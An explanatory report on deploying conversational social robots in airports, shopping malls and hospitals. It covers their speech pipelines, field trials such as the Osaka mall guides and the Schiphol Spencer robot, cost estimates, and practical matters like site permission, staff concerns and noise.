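# Deploying social robots in airports, shopping malls and hospitals: safety, reliability and public acceptance

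## What social robots in public places are and how they work

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or facial expression. Airports, shopping malls and hospitals put these robots where anyone can walk up to them, mostly to greet visitors, answer questions, give directions or entertain. Researchers began trying them in Japanese malls in the 2000s. Recent ones usually use a language model, an AI system trained on text, to compose their replies, so they can respond to questions that nobody scripted.

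Researchers have no agreed definition of a social robot. In *What Makes a Robot Social?*, Henschel, Laban and Cross (2021) cite an earlier analysis of journal articles that found some recurring traits: a physical body, at least partial autonomy, and interactions with people that observers interpret as social. *Application of Social Robots in Healthcare* cites a stricter definition by Bartneck and Forlizzi, under which the robot must also follow the norms of behaviour that people expect of it. *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation* (2026) gives a looser definition that includes any machine that users may interpret as having social abilities.

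The main dispute over the term "social robot" is whether it includes software without a body. *Health Care Social Robots in the Age of Generative AI* notes that the term could be stretched to cover chatbots, but considers only physical robots because physical work is so important in care. In public places, a body also matters because it can fall on someone or block a corridor. The name a site gives a device is a poor guide to whether it is a social robot. Beijing Shijitan Hospital lends patients what it calls an accompanying robot, which the Beijing Daily (北京日报) report *北京多家医院智慧服务上新 AI机器人全流程陪伴患者就诊* (2026) describes as a palm-sized device with a screen and spoken directions. It is a useful navigation aid, but not a social robot in the sense used here.

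### Bodies, faces and voices

The simplest robot body stays where staff put it. Furhat, for example, is a table-top head with two motors to turn it and a projector that shows an animated face on a mask from behind. It is a face-display robot, meaning a social robot whose face is an image on a screen or a mask, usually on a fixed or wheeled body. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes three days with a Furhat in a large British church that is also a visitor attraction.

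Wheels let a robot approach people or lead them somewhere, but the robot then has to track its own position. Pepper, which has a wheeled base and a tablet on its chest, is a humanoid, meaning a robot with a roughly human body plan, whether it stands on legs, wheels or a fixed base. Legs make a robot's shape most like a person's, but a legged robot has to keep its balance even when it only needs to stand and talk. In *Including Front-Line Workers as Primary Stakeholders in Public-Space HRI*, Foster, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2024) chose Nao, a small legged humanoid, to comfort children in emergency departments.

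Some humanoids, called androids, imitate a real person's skin, hair and face. A hospital in Nanjing planned to have an android answer patients' questions but removed it in November 2026 after a complaint that it looked frightening, according to the Chinese outlet Upstream News (上游新闻, *医院机器人吓人 恐怖谷效应 仿真机器人的惊吓风波*, 2026).

Two related technologies do much the same work as social robots. One is the screen avatar, an animated person with no robot body. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) treats the choice between physical, virtual and disembodied forms as a basic design decision, and Boston's Logan airport chose a virtual form for Amelia, its life-size concierge (Falconer, *Boston Logan introduces Amelia*, 2026). The other is the robot through which a remote employee speaks. All Nippon Airways is placing robots named newme at regional Japanese airports, with staff at Kansai International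 Airport handling the enquiries (Falconer, *ANA and avatarin roll out remote passenger support using 'newme' robots*, 2026).

A visitor cannot always tell from a robot's body whether a person or a language model is composing its words. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes two Teleco robots, small figures with screen faces on wheeled bases, that ran side by side at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. A remote operator spoke through one robot. When the operator pressed a button, for instance to ask for support in the conversation, a language model wrote lines for the other robot to speak.

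### "Where is gate 24?"

San José's airport in California stationed its humanoid robot José at gate 24, according to Future Travel Experience's *San José Mineta International Airport launches AI-powered IntBot humanoid robot*. When a traveller asks a social robot for directions, most current systems pass the question through a chain of separate programs, from speech recognition to a language model to speech synthesis. Some single models can turn spoken questions directly into spoken replies. However, *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation* (Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira, 2026) explains that developers often keep the chain because it gives them clearer control over safety, the robot's role and outside tools such as a site database.

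Before anyone speaks, a social robot's software has to detect that someone wants to interact. Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, ran a guide robot in an Osaka mall with a camera that measured depth as well as colour. The software located each person relative to the robot and turned the robot's gaze to the nearest. In a group, the robot needs more than distance to choose whom to address. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) describes a robot in which one classifier decides whether to speak, and another model then selects whom to address and what kind of remark to make. Robots can mistake looking for wanting to talk. A Furhat robot in a church, for example, started conversations with visitors who stared at it in silence and then walked off.

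Speech recognition software converts the traveller's speech into text while they are still talking, and revises the text as more speech arrives. Judging when the traveller has finished is harder. Robots commonly wait for a fixed silence, such as half a second or a second, but this feels slow and fails when background noise fills the gap.

Inoue and colleagues used a model that predicts the end of a turn directly from the audio. Ten times a second, it estimates who will be talking during the next two seconds. It divides those two seconds into four slots, and in each slot each of the two speakers is either talking or silent, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. The robot uses the predictions for the first 0.6 seconds to time its reply, and falls back on the cloud recogniser's final transcript when the prediction fails. The combined system replied after 1.15 seconds on average, against 2.14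 seconds for the cloud recogniser alone. Each version ran for a single day, so differences in the network or the crowd may account for some of the gap. The microphone can also miss speech. At the Expo, Lala and colleagues traced the cases they saw mainly to visitors who spoke too quietly or turned to talk to the Teleco whose microphone was not in use.

A language model's general training is not a reliable source for a particular terminal's floor plan, so developers connect the model to a database. The Osaka robot's software combined the conversation so far with information about the mall before asking the model for a reply. An airport robot also needs live data, because the flight leaving from a gate can change within minutes. If the record is out of date, the robot can send a traveller to the wrong place even when every other step works.

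The language model then writes a reply from the question, the earlier conversation and the retrieved facts. It may hallucinate, meaning that it writes a fluent statement that is false or has no source.

The robot also needs time to write its answer, and people repeat themselves or leave if it stays silent. Okafuji and colleagues tried to fill this silence in a Japanese mall over three weekdays in January 2026. As soon as the system could predict a visitor's intention, a small model prepared a short opening phrase while a larger one wrote the real answer. The phrase was limited to ten Japanese characters and could not state facts, so that a wrong guess would do less harm.

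Without an opening phrase, the robot took 2.45 seconds on average to start speaking. A stock filler such as "I see" cut this to 0.94 seconds, and a tailored phrase cut it to 1.15. The gap before the real answer was shorter after the tailored phrase (0.43 seconds) than after the filler (0.74 seconds). These times exclude the wait for the transcript to appear, so visitors waited somewhat longer. The researchers marked 20 of the 251 tailored phrases as breakdowns, such as "Are you looking for something?" in response to "Where is UNIQLO?"

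**Speaking and gesturing.** A speech synthesiser reads the sentence aloud while the robot looks at the traveller and perhaps points. Pointing helps only if the software has correctly recorded which way the robot is facing. The robot must also be loud enough to hear. At the Expo, Lala and colleagues used a louder speaker in the base instead of Teleco's own small ones. The Osaka mall robot's microphone was off while it spoke, so that the speech recogniser would not pick up the robot's own voice. As a result, the robot would not have heard a traveller who interrupted with "no, 24, not 34".

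### The parties

That one answer depends on several organisations. The maker builds the robot. In the Osaka mall trial, this was the Japanese firm Vstone, which makes the 30-centimetre humanoid Sota. A model supplier, OpenAI in this trial, provides the language model. Google provided the speech recognition. An integrator fits the parts together and loads the site's information, which in Osaka was done by the research team from the company CyberAgent and two universities. The operator is the airport, mall, hospital or tenant that deploys the robot.

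One firm can hold more than one of these roles, and announcements do not always separate them. The Massachusetts Port Authority, which operates Logan airport, names two partners for Amelia, Proto Hologram and Holomedia AI. In Shanghai, the Grand Halls, a riverside cultural landmark, runs a humanoid guide with Shanghai Embodied Intelligence Technology. That company's chief operating officer told China Daily that it would use the work there to improve its robots (*Shanghai landmark launches humanoid robot service*, 2026).

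Social robots also depend on people on site. A handler watches the robot, restarts it and frees it when it gets stuck. Site staff, such as receptionists, guards, nurses and shop workers, can become handlers without anyone planning it. Foster and colleagues point out that these workers may end up giving hands-on technical support, especially when the developers are far away, yet projects consult them less often than managers or visitors.

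A deployment that counts only users, who choose to interact with the robot, will miss bystanders, who share the space without having made that choice. In the church, for example, a couple taking photographs leaned on the plinth that held the robot's microphone, and one visitor did not want the robot to start talking because it might spoil the quiet for others.

### Why public sites are hard

People who encounter a robot in a terminal or lobby have not read an information sheet or agreed in advance to meet it, as laboratory participants usually have, and most are unsure how to begin. Blair and colleagues reported that some visitors filmed the robot with phones held up in front of their faces, which hid them from its camera. Others tapped or picked up the microphone, apparently mistaking it for a button. Children and adults touched the robot's face, crowds formed around a system meant for one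 speaker, and many people never noticed it. These reports come from one observer's field notes, without video or counts, so they show that these behaviours occur, but not how often.

Noise is the most familiar difficulty. Lala and colleagues worked in an Expo hall with strong echoes, neighbouring exhibits and at times heavy rain. Their software divided the sound around the Teleco robot into four directional channels and listened to a channel whose sector, 60 degrees wide and two metres deep, contained the nearest person. In a laboratory test with one speaker, added noise raised the share of wrongly recognised characters only from 6.71 to 7.18 percent. Privacy rules kept the team from collecting data at the Expo, but they report that recognition worked there in most cases.

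The mix of people makes the rest of the chain harder to get right. Children need simpler sentences, and older visitors may speak slowly or repeat themselves, so a rule that treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn will cut some of them off. Visitors also speak many languages. The church robot handled six, and the announcements for José and Amelia promise more than 50 and up to 40 respectively, but those promises may be hard to keep when a tired traveller speaks in a loud hall. Hospital visitors may be ill or frightened, and *“把人吓飞”的仿真机器人进医院，合适吗* (席, 2026), a China Youth Daily commentary on the Nanjing robot, argues that any scare is worse in a hospital.

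People also have little time to learn how to use a public robot. A traveller with a flight to catch may give it a few seconds and never use it again, whereas someone with a voice assistant at home learns over weeks which phrasings work. Nearly everyone who uses a public robot is therefore a beginner.

### Deployments from the first mall trials to 2026

The table includes commercial pilots and services as well as field trials, which are studies in real settings with the people who happen to be there. Most of the 2026 entries outside research come from launch announcements or news reports, which more reliably record that a robot started than when it stopped. Amelia and Sara are included for comparison. Sara is a check-in robot that Emirates now regards as a first prototype, according to *Scan, weigh, tag* (Ata, 2026).

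| Robot | Place and date | Body | Job | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie | Japanese malls; papers from 2010 to 2017 | Humanoid on wheels | Talking with shoppers, offering information | Research trials | Foster and colleagues |
| Pepper | Shopping malls; project paper 2016 | Humanoid on wheels | Talking with visitors | Research project | Foster and colleagues |
| FRAnny (Furhat) | Frankfurt Airport, 2018 | Fixed head, projected face | Multilingual concierge | Maker announced it in 2018 | Foster and colleagues |
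| Nao | Two children's emergency departments, Canada, 2024 | Small legged humanoid | Distracting children during needle insertion | In development in 2024, clinical trial to follow | Foster and colleagues |
| Sota | LaLaport EXPOCITY mall, Osaka, February 2025 | Fixed 30 cm humanoid | Directions | Two-day field trial, over | Inoue and colleagues |
| ERICA | Expo 2025, Osaka, August 2025 | Seated android | Listening and light conversation | Six-day demonstration, over | Lala and colleagues |
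| Teleco (two) | Expo 2025, Osaka, August 2025 | Screen face on wheeled base | Conversation, one robot with a remote speaker | Six-day demonstration, over | Lala and colleagues |
| Guide robot | Mall in Japan, January 2026 | Small humanoid | Directions | Three-day field trial, over | Okafuji and colleagues |
| José | San José airport, Terminal B, from March 2026 | Humanoid | Greeting, answering questions | Four-month pilot | Future Travel Experience |
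| "Number 001" | Grand Halls, Shanghai, from June 2026 | Humanoid | Tours, answering questions | In service at launch | China Daily |
| newme | Regional airports, Japan, from August 2026 | Robot with a remote employee | Passenger enquiries | Rollout under way, after tests at Haneda | Falconer |
| Amelia | Logan airport, Boston, September 2026 | Screen avatar, no robot body | Directions, live waiting times | Pilot | Falconer |
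| Sara | Emirates, Dubai; report of September 2026 | Check-in robot with face and passport scanning | Check-in | Prototype, successors due in early 2027 | Ata |
| Lifelike enquiry robot | Jiangsu Province Hospital, Nanjing, November 2026 | Android | Answering patients' questions (planned) | Hospital removed it on 26 November, return undecided | 上游新闻 |

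## Choosing the robot's job and its form

An operator should decide which job it wants done before deciding whether a robot should do it. The best guide is a record of what visitors already ask. Falconer reports that All Nippon Airways and its partner avatarin analysed more than 25,000 customer interactions at Haneda airport before they took their staffed newme robots to regional airports. A hospital can get a rough version of this record by having its receptionists tally questions for two weeks. If half the questions are about how to find the X-ray department, a better sign may prevent most of those and would need less upkeep than a robot.

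A sign works when the answer is the same for everyone and rarely changes. A phone app can go with the visitor, but the visitor has to install or at least open it. Screens can show maps and live data to people willing to walk up and read them. A remote employee can deal with the occasional question that no database covers, and an employee on the spot can also fetch a wheelchair or call a nurse. A robot is worth considering only if it does a particular job better than the best of these, or does it at hours when no staff are there.

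### Which jobs can tolerate a wrong answer

Any robot that runs on a language model will sometimes give a wrong answer. How much this matters depends on the harm the answer could do and whether the person can check it before acting.

| Job | What a mistake could cost | Can the person check first? | Suitable for a robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting, entertaining | Embarrassment, or a fright | There is little to check | Yes, with care in hospitals |
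| Advertising | A wasted walk or a disappointing purchase | Yes, at the shop | Yes |
| Directions | A few minutes, or more for someone ill or late | Usually, against signs or a map | Yes, with the route on a screen |
| Live flight information | A missed flight | Yes, on the departure board | Only with a live data feed |
| Leading people to a place | A missed flight or appointment | Hardly, once they are following | Only after long testing on site |
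| Check-in | A wrong seat, bag tag or booking | Partly, on the boarding pass | If the booking system catches errors |
| Questions about symptoms | Late treatment, injury or death | No | No, staff should answer |

The same job can be safe for one person and risky for another. A shopper given wrong directions to a café loses two minutes, but a patient given wrong directions to the emergency department could be seriously harmed by the delay. The operator can also make the robot's answers easier to check. If the robot only says "gate 24", the traveller has to trust it or find a board. If its screen also shows the flight number, the destination and the time of the last update, the traveller can at least notice that the robot has looked up the wrong flight.

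Leading someone to a gate is riskier than telling them the way, even though it looks more helpful. People who follow a guide stop reading the signs, so if the robot has the wrong destination, they may not find out until they arrive. Not having to find the way is also much of a guide's appeal. Joosse, Knuppe and colleagues cite earlier work in which visitors to historic places preferred a guide because they did not have to worry about the route or carry a map.

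Questions about symptoms are unsuitable for a robot, because a visitor who asks whether a chest pain can wait does not know the answer and has no way to check the robot's reply in the lobby. Even if a hospital robot is only meant to give directions, visitors may not know this and will still ask it about symptoms. Its software therefore needs a fixed response that sends them to a nurse without assessing the symptoms.

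### What a body adds in a shopping mall

The best-supported advantage of a robot's body is that people notice it and come over. Shiomi, Shinozawa and colleagues (2013), in *Recommendation effects of a social robot for advertisement-use context*, put a 50-inch screen with a mouse and a coupon printer in the main corridor of a Japanese mall. They ran it alone, then beside a 30-centimetre robot, then beside a 120-centimetre one, for four hours each on weekdays. The screen alone drew 7 users while 5,698 people walked past. It drew 95 users with the small robot and 154 with the larger one, although fewer people came by that day.

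The installation was meant to get people to print coupons, but most of the extra users did not print one. Only 14 people did so with the small robot and 8 with the larger one. Many of the rest asked for directions and left, so directions may have been what they wanted. The small robot spoke first to 25 people, but all 14 of its coupons went to people who had started the conversation themselves.

In this trial, a human operator listened to the visitors and selected what they had said, so the results show what a body can do when the robot doesn't have to understand speech. Each version ran on only one day, and a mouse-driven screen is a weak comparison by today's standards.

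In a second trial, Shiomi and colleagues tested whether the small robot's recommendations influenced people. When it recommended a single restaurant or food court, 10 of 118 people printed that coupon, compared with 1 of 138 when it let people choose from all the coupons. People printed the most coupons overall, 19 from 104 people, when the robot showed them everything and then offered a recommendation, but only one of those coupons was for the recommended place. A mall that wants to promote one tenant would therefore program the robot differently from a mall that wants visitors to find something they like. Visitors have no way of checking why the robot recommended a particular shop.

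A later trial by Okafuji, Ozaki and colleagues (2021), *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall*, compared a robot with people doing the same work. In the summer of 2019, they stood the small humanoid Sota on a table in an Osaka mall. To stop passers-by, it greeted them, sang and danced, or acted as if it had a headache and muttered that it was in trouble. Anyone who stopped heard a 13- to 26-second talk about a shop and then received a voucher for a bottle of water. That November, four people with experience of handing out flyers each did the job for a day.

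| Who tried to stop people | Passers-by | Stopped | Took a voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, greeting | 26,044 | 1,501 (5.8%) | 406 (1.6%) |
| Robot, "in trouble" | 16,205 | 1,721 (10.6%) | 582 (3.6%) |
| Robot, dancing | 24,393 | 1,876 (7.7%) | 380 (1.6%) |
| Four human advertisers | 18,627 | 463 (2.5%) | 294 (1.6%) |

The robot stopped more people than the humans did, but was worse at keeping their attention. About 64 percent of those who stopped for a human took a voucher, compared with 34 percent for the robot, excluding groups of unaccompanied children, whom its sensors could not detect reliably. Dancing was the least effective way to keep people's attention, and Okafuji and colleagues suspect that those who came for the dance lost interest when the robot started talking about a shop.

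The comparison is rough because the humans worked in a different season and could use a leaflet, and one of them handed out 205 of the 294 vouchers. The paper's text reports a higher success rate for this advertiser than its counts imply, but on either figure the robot "in trouble" reached a larger share of passers-by. The trick would work badly in a hospital corridor, where a robot muttering that it needs help could alarm patients or call a nurse away from them.

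Both trials kept the robot in one spot. A robot on wheels can go to shoppers instead, but a lot then depends on whom it picks. In a mall test published in 2013, one robot predicted where people were walking, chose someone who did not seem busy and approached them from the front. It succeeded in 55.9 percent of its approaches, against 35.1 percent for a simpler method. Shiomi's coupon figures give some reason to doubt that people whom a robot has approached will go on to use the service, though those people may have been less interested to begin with.

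Shiomi and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which four mobile robots interacted with 414 people in a mall and got 15 of them to visit a shop. A robot's body is therefore easiest to justify in a mall when the aim is to attract attention. If the aim is sales or useful answers, the operator should count those separately.

### The guide robot at Schiphol

A fixed screen cannot lead people through a building, but a robot can. Spencer, a guide robot from a three-year European research project, guided passengers of the airline KLM at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in March 2016. Triebel, Evers and colleagues (2015) intended it for first-time flyers, people who know little of any foreign language and passengers who need special assistance. According to KLM (2016), the robot scanned passengers' boarding passes and set off for the gate, matching its speed to the group's and telling them how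 far they still had to go.

There is little evidence from passengers. *A guide robot at the airport* (2017) reports that the robot guided nine groups in the first field trial, at a site identified only as one of the world's twenty busiest airports. Nine groups are enough to show that the robot could do the job, but far too few to estimate how often it would fail. The trial's published summary mentions no comparison group of passengers who followed the signs.

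People on the project described it rather differently. In Örebro University's *Spencer*, the project manager Kai Arras called the project a tremendous success and said that the robot had acted "safely and without disruption". Evers, whose group at the University of Twente worked on the robot's social behaviour, writes that other passengers constantly stopped it for selfies and some tried to distract it or block its way. This frustrated the people it was guiding. Both accounts may be right, since passers-by can interfere with a robot that causes the airport no trouble.

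Evers adds that people regard a guide robot as "theirs" while they are using it. One participant in a test run was pleased when the robot seemed to ignore a stranger and kept going. But a robot has to stop for anyone who steps in front of it, so any passer-by can delay the whole group. Such delays are worst for passengers with a tight connection, who might seem to need a guide most. An operator who still wants a guide robot could begin with short routes and passengers who have time to spare, and have a handler walk along.

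### Conversation, and a watch that did better

A robot whose body attracts people could also chat with them. *Conversational agents for intelligent buildings* describes a talking host that a university tested for one of its campus buildings, with versions for Google Home speakers, Android phones and a Furhat robot. The host answered questions about finding rooms, free computers and events, and could also make open-ended small talk.

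*It's Good to Chat* (2020) compared the full system with a version that only handled tasks. People completed their tasks about equally well with both, but said they would be significantly happier to talk to the task-only version in future.

*Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation* sums up this work as a social robot that brought little benefit. That goes further than the comparison allows, because both groups had a talking host and the study did not compare it with a sign or an empty lobby. The finding is that small talk added little. The 2026 paper also passes on three recommendations from the study:

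- The system should concentrate on relevant information and tasks.
- It should offer social chat only when someone asks for it.
- Its topics should suit the place, since people are less willing to talk about personal preferences in public.

These fit an airport or a hospital at least as well as a campus, but they fit a mall less well if the robot's job there is to entertain.

The 2026 experiment tested whether people need the robot once they have set off. Twenty-four participants, mostly students and staff at a Finnish university, followed spoken directions past coloured shapes on the walls. Each tried three arrangements: consulting only a stationary Pepper robot, wearing a smartwatch with the same assistant, and starting with the robot, then asking the assistant to move to the watch.

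Seventeen participants preferred the watch alone, seven preferred the hand-off, and none preferred the robot alone. Participants also rated the robot alone as more mentally demanding than either of the other options. Some memorised part of the route, walked until they forgot the rest, and then returned to Pepper's tablet to read the next steps.

The researchers found no significant difference in walking time or errors and concluded that the hand-off did not worsen performance. With 24 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The average walking time was 141 seconds with the robot, 158 with the watch and 193 with the hand-off. The setting also favoured the watch, because the researchers ran the experiment at quiet times of day and supplied the watch with the assistant already running. A traveller would have to own such a device and install the site's software,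 perhaps while late for a flight.

Some participants still thought the robot would be useful as a starting point. One said they would go to it first in a building they did not know. Another would talk to it when strolling but not when in a hurry. One inexpensive option is for the robot to answer the question and then show a code that puts the route on the visitor's phone, so that it does not have to accompany them.

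### Matching the body to the job

Each ability added to a robot's body gives it a new way to fail, so it makes sense to choose the simplest body that can do the job.

| Form | What it makes possible | What it adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Screen avatar | Large text, maps, many languages | Little physical risk, but people may walk past it |
| Fixed head or small humanoid on a stand | Eye contact, small gestures, a visible place to ask | Visitors can pull it over, and crowds can block a corridor |
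| Robot on wheels | Approaching people, leading them | Collisions, trips, blocked exits, getting lost |
| Full-size humanoid on legs | A humanlike stance, dancing, large gestures | Falls onto people, blows from moving limbs |
| Android | A close likeness to a person | Some visitors find it frightening |
| Robot with a remote employee | Human judgement without a person on site | No service when the connection or the employee is missing |

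Height matters too. Shiomi and colleagues put both of their robots on stands so that visitors met them at the same eye level. One participant in the watch experiment disliked having to bend down to Pepper, which is about the size of a child. A wheelchair user might find Pepper easier to face than a robot of adult height.

Unlike a stationary robot, a robot that leads people drives away from the people it is talking to. Joosse and colleagues raised this problem for Spencer, which needed both a head and a screen. If the head faces forward, the robot seems to watch where it is going but turns its back on the group. The designer can point the eyes at the route and the screen at the followers.

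Comparisons between robots and staff usually pay too little attention to the remote employee. Falconer reports that All Nippon Airways wants its newme service to help passengers at off-peak times or when few employees are on site between flights. One person can then cover places that each need someone only occasionally. The employee can also admit to not knowing an answer and phone a colleague. The saving shrinks if passengers at several airports ask for help at once, because they have to queue for the same person.

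### From trial to routine use

Many airports were still testing robots in the autumn of 2026. *PIT advances robotics, AI and computer vision to enhance passenger service* (Falconer, 2026) describes Pittsburgh's airport as testing robotics in its terminal operations. San José's pilot and Emirates' prototype are other examples.

*Part 2* (Falconer, 2026) introduced six interviews about "physical AI", meaning machines that can perceive the physical world and act in it. The interviewees included the operators of Frankfurt, Munich, Zurich, Rome and Tampa airports. They generally agreed that an airport should start from an operational problem rather than from the technology. They wanted to see measurable benefits, involve employees early, and expand only as the evidence came in. The obstacles they named to routine use included safety, existing infrastructure, staff readiness and the business case.

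This is sensible advice, but little of it is specific to talking robots, because the interviews also covered baggage handling and driverless vehicles. *Ground Handling (7)* (2026), a guest article from Lufthansa's innovation unit on why airlines and airports hardly invest in robotics, has the same limitation because it is about work done around the aircraft. If money is short even for robots that can replace heavy labour, a robot greeter in the terminal will need a good justification.

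All Nippon Airways plans to consider more locations for newme after measuring its effect on customer satisfaction and operations. An operator can go further and set limits before a pilot begins, such as the most it will pay per useful answer and the most staff hours it will use to rescue the robot. Without such limits, a pilot that draws crowds and photographs will look like a success even if it doesn't help the enquiry desk.

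### What a useful answer costs

Suppose a robot costs 3,000 euros a month, including rent, software and support, and gives 200 useful answers a day. Over a 30-day month, that is 6,000 answers at 0.50 euros each. If people would otherwise have got 160 of those 200 daily answers from a sign or an employee, the robot adds only 40 a day, or 1,200 a month, at 2.50 euros each.

The figures are invented, but the gap between them is what to look for in a supplier's proposal. The robot's log shows the number of conversations, but measuring the number of additional answers requires a comparison. The operator could alternate robot days with days that have only a screen or a sign, much as Shiomi and colleagues did, and count the questions at the enquiry desk on both kinds of day.

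The other 160 answers may still save staff time. If 100 of those people a day would each have taken a minute at the desk, the robot frees 50 staff hours a month. At 25 euros an hour, that is worth 1,250 euros, provided the staff have other work to do in that time. A handler who spends two hours a day watching and restarting the robot costs 1,500 euros a month at the same wage, which is more than the robot saves.

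The cost of wrong answers belongs in the sum as well. If the robot gives ten wrong answers a day on top of the 200 useful ones, and one in fifty of the wrong ones makes someone miss a flight at a cost of 200 euros, that adds six missed flights and 1,200 euros a month, or another euro for each additional answer. Some of those travellers would have found the gate from the signs, so wrong answers can harm people who never needed the robot.

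The cost of using people instead also varies. The advertisers in the Osaka mall earned 9,500 yen a day plus 500 yen for every ten vouchers. By the paper's counts, that is about 95 yen a voucher for the most successful of the four and about 420 yen for the least successful. In the euro example, an employee on 25 euros an hour would match the robot's 2.50 euros by answering ten questions an hour that would otherwise have gone unanswered. That may be easy in a busy terminal, but at a regional airport between flights there may not be ten people with questions. Paying for part of a remote employee's time could cost less there than either the robot or an on-site employee.

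## Preparing the site and keeping the robot running

A handler's time can cost more than a robot saves, and handlers spend some of that time on problems the team could have found before opening day. Researchers rarely publish such problems, so new teams tend to repeat old mistakes. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) collected such problems in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, drawing on 42 years of combined experience with public robots in North America and Europe. They then interviewed six other researchers and added what was missing.

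Their checklist has 48 topics, grouped by when they come up (before, during or after the deployment) and by whether they concern the robot, the people who meet or study it, or the public site. The table lists some of them.

| | Robot | Human | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Choose robot and site together, visit and test on site, find charging points | Plan consent, data protection and storage, train the team | Get approval and network access, keep emergency exits clear |
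| During | Schedule someone to support the robot, maintain it, write down changes | Help members of the public, check that privacy signs are visible, give the team breaks | Keep in touch with site staff, recheck access and safety |
| After | Remove the robot, check its condition and the data it holds | Return cameras, store recordings, blur faces | Clean up, send the results to the site and the public |

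Sydney Thompson, one of the authors, tried the checklist in 2025 in a university rotunda that was open to the public. Thompson knew the robot but not the site or the handlers. The event coordinators wanted a much more detailed plan than people at earlier sites had wanted, and the checklist helped Thompson anticipate their concerns.

The robot still broke down. More people came than Thompson expected, so the robot moved more than expected. After several hours one of its motors overheated and had to cool before anyone could restart the robot. Nobody had tested it among so many people. The checklist includes testing on site, but a test in a quiet hour would probably have missed this fault. An operator could run the robot for a full day at the busiest time of the week before announcing the robot to the public.

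This was a single deployment, run by one of the people who wrote the checklist and with no comparison, so it can't show how many problems the checklist prevents. The checklist is also designed for a temporary research project, so an airport that keeps a robot for years has to add items such as cleaning, software updates and cover for handlers on leave.

### Permission from the site

A site can withdraw its permission when its management changes. In *Into the Wild*, Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues (2025) describe trying to place a multilingual Furhat robot in the student services centre of a British university to answer common questions from new international students. They sent numerous emails before getting a first meeting. A new manager who hadn't known about the project later met them and agreed to a start in January 2024. Shortly before that date, the management changed again and the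 centre cancelled.

The researchers took several months to regain the centre's support. They met the managers online, showed them videos of the robot and all the dialogues it might hold, and explained that the study required only a table. The centre then cooperated fully, and the study went ahead just before the 2024/25 academic year.

The other site was a drop-in service for refugees and asylum seekers at a Scottish charity. Ashkenazi had volunteered there for two years, but the staff refused the robot at first because they had not seen it working and couldn't imagine how the service would run with it in the room. After a group demonstration they felt more positive, though they preferred to have it in their lounge, where people could choose whether to approach it.

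Seeing the robot also gave the staff ideas for what it could do. One manager suggested that it could enrol refugees in English courses, but the staff were reluctant to open their database and the colleges did not cooperate. The staff then asked for help with a free bicycle scheme whose English instructions many visitors struggled to follow, and the researchers agreed.

Ashkenazi and colleagues conclude that live demonstrations were essential, but they also report that the student centre changed its mind after watching videos. They made other concessions at both sites too, so the demonstrations may not fully explain why the sites agreed. Still, a demonstration is cheap and lets staff object to something specific.

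A short written agreement lets the next manager see what was arranged. It can name the place, the dates, the robot's topics and the person who may stop the trial. In a mall, the landlord may have to agree as well as the tenant. A hospital's infection-control and IT departments may each be able to block a robot even if the director supports it. Researchers who ran two robotic rubbish bins in New York plazas in 2022 and 2023 got written permission from the business district that managed the site and a certificate of insurance against accidental damage.

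### Staff whose work changes

The people who will work beside the robot know things their managers may not. Before Foster and colleagues put a Pepper in a large building at the University of Glasgow, the university's services department told them to base its conversation on the IT helpdesk. The researchers then followed two members of the student support team for three hours each. Many of the questions were about directions, toilets and printers, so the researchers added those topics.

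After a week with the robot, the support team's feedback was mostly positive, like that of visitors. Library staff, who had the robot for one day, were less pleased. "It is threatening my job," said one employee, who would not want it as a team member. One remark doesn't show how common this fear is, but a single worried employee at the front desk can do a lot to discourage visitors from using a robot. The services department enjoyed the robot but suggested that the next version might be a chatbot on an app or website.

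Operators usually respond to employees' fear of being replaced by saying that the robot will support staff. This reassures people only if it is true. If the business case includes saving 50 staff hours a month, the operator should tell employees whether those hours will go to other work or be cut from the rota.

Extra work is a more immediate complaint. Foster and colleagues cite a Japanese care home where staff gave up a robot called Hug after a few days because wheeling it from room to room was cumbersome and cut into their time with residents. A stationary greeter doesn't need to be moved, but somebody still has to start, clean and restart it, and deal with the visitors it has misunderstood. Staff could record the time this takes during the first two weeks, before they get used to doing it unpaid.

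Talking only to management before a robot arrives can leave staff uneasy. *Studying Drink-Serving Service Robots in the Real World*, by Langedijk, Odabasi and colleagues, describes tests in two care homes, a university canteen and a concert hall lobby. At the German care home, the researchers held long remote discussions with management, but some staff and residents took no part in the preparations. Many residents later signed consent forms, but staff were more reluctant. The researchers suspect that staff did not know what to expect, and recommend meeting them in person beforehand.

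### Visiting at the hour of use

Liang and colleagues advise visiting the site at about the time of day the robot will be there. A team that visits a station at night learns little about its conditions during the day. The researchers suggest using the visit to test the Wi-Fi in several places, find power sockets and look for anything that could stop the robot's wheels or confuse its sensors, such as gutters, stairs and tactile paving.

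**Noise.** The drink-serving robot was loud enough when the concert hall lobby was fairly empty, but too quiet once more people had gathered for a show. Older people in the care homes had trouble understanding its synthetic voice, and researchers often had to repeat every sentence. Langedijk and colleagues also found that when the robot guided a resident, its loudspeakers faced forward, away from the person walking behind it. An airport guide robot with the same layout would be hard to hear in a terminal.

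**Light.** The robot's cameras need enough light to detect people, and its screen must be readable in bright light. A lobby with a glass front may be too dark for the cameras in the evening and too bright to read the screen at noon, so it needs a visit at each time.

**Network.** If speech recognition and the language model run in the cloud, the robot cannot understand or reply when the connection is weak. This can happen at midday, when hundreds of visitors' phones may be using the same network. Langedijk and colleagues note that a team may have to bring its own network equipment if the site cannot provide a connection.

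**Movement of people.** The New York team temporarily moved its robots to a traffic island, an open plaza with a subway entrance in the middle and several pharmacies nearby. People had established routes across it, and many complained that the robots were a hazard. Weather also affects how people move. On a rainy day in Thompson's rotunda, people who would normally have walked through stayed inside.

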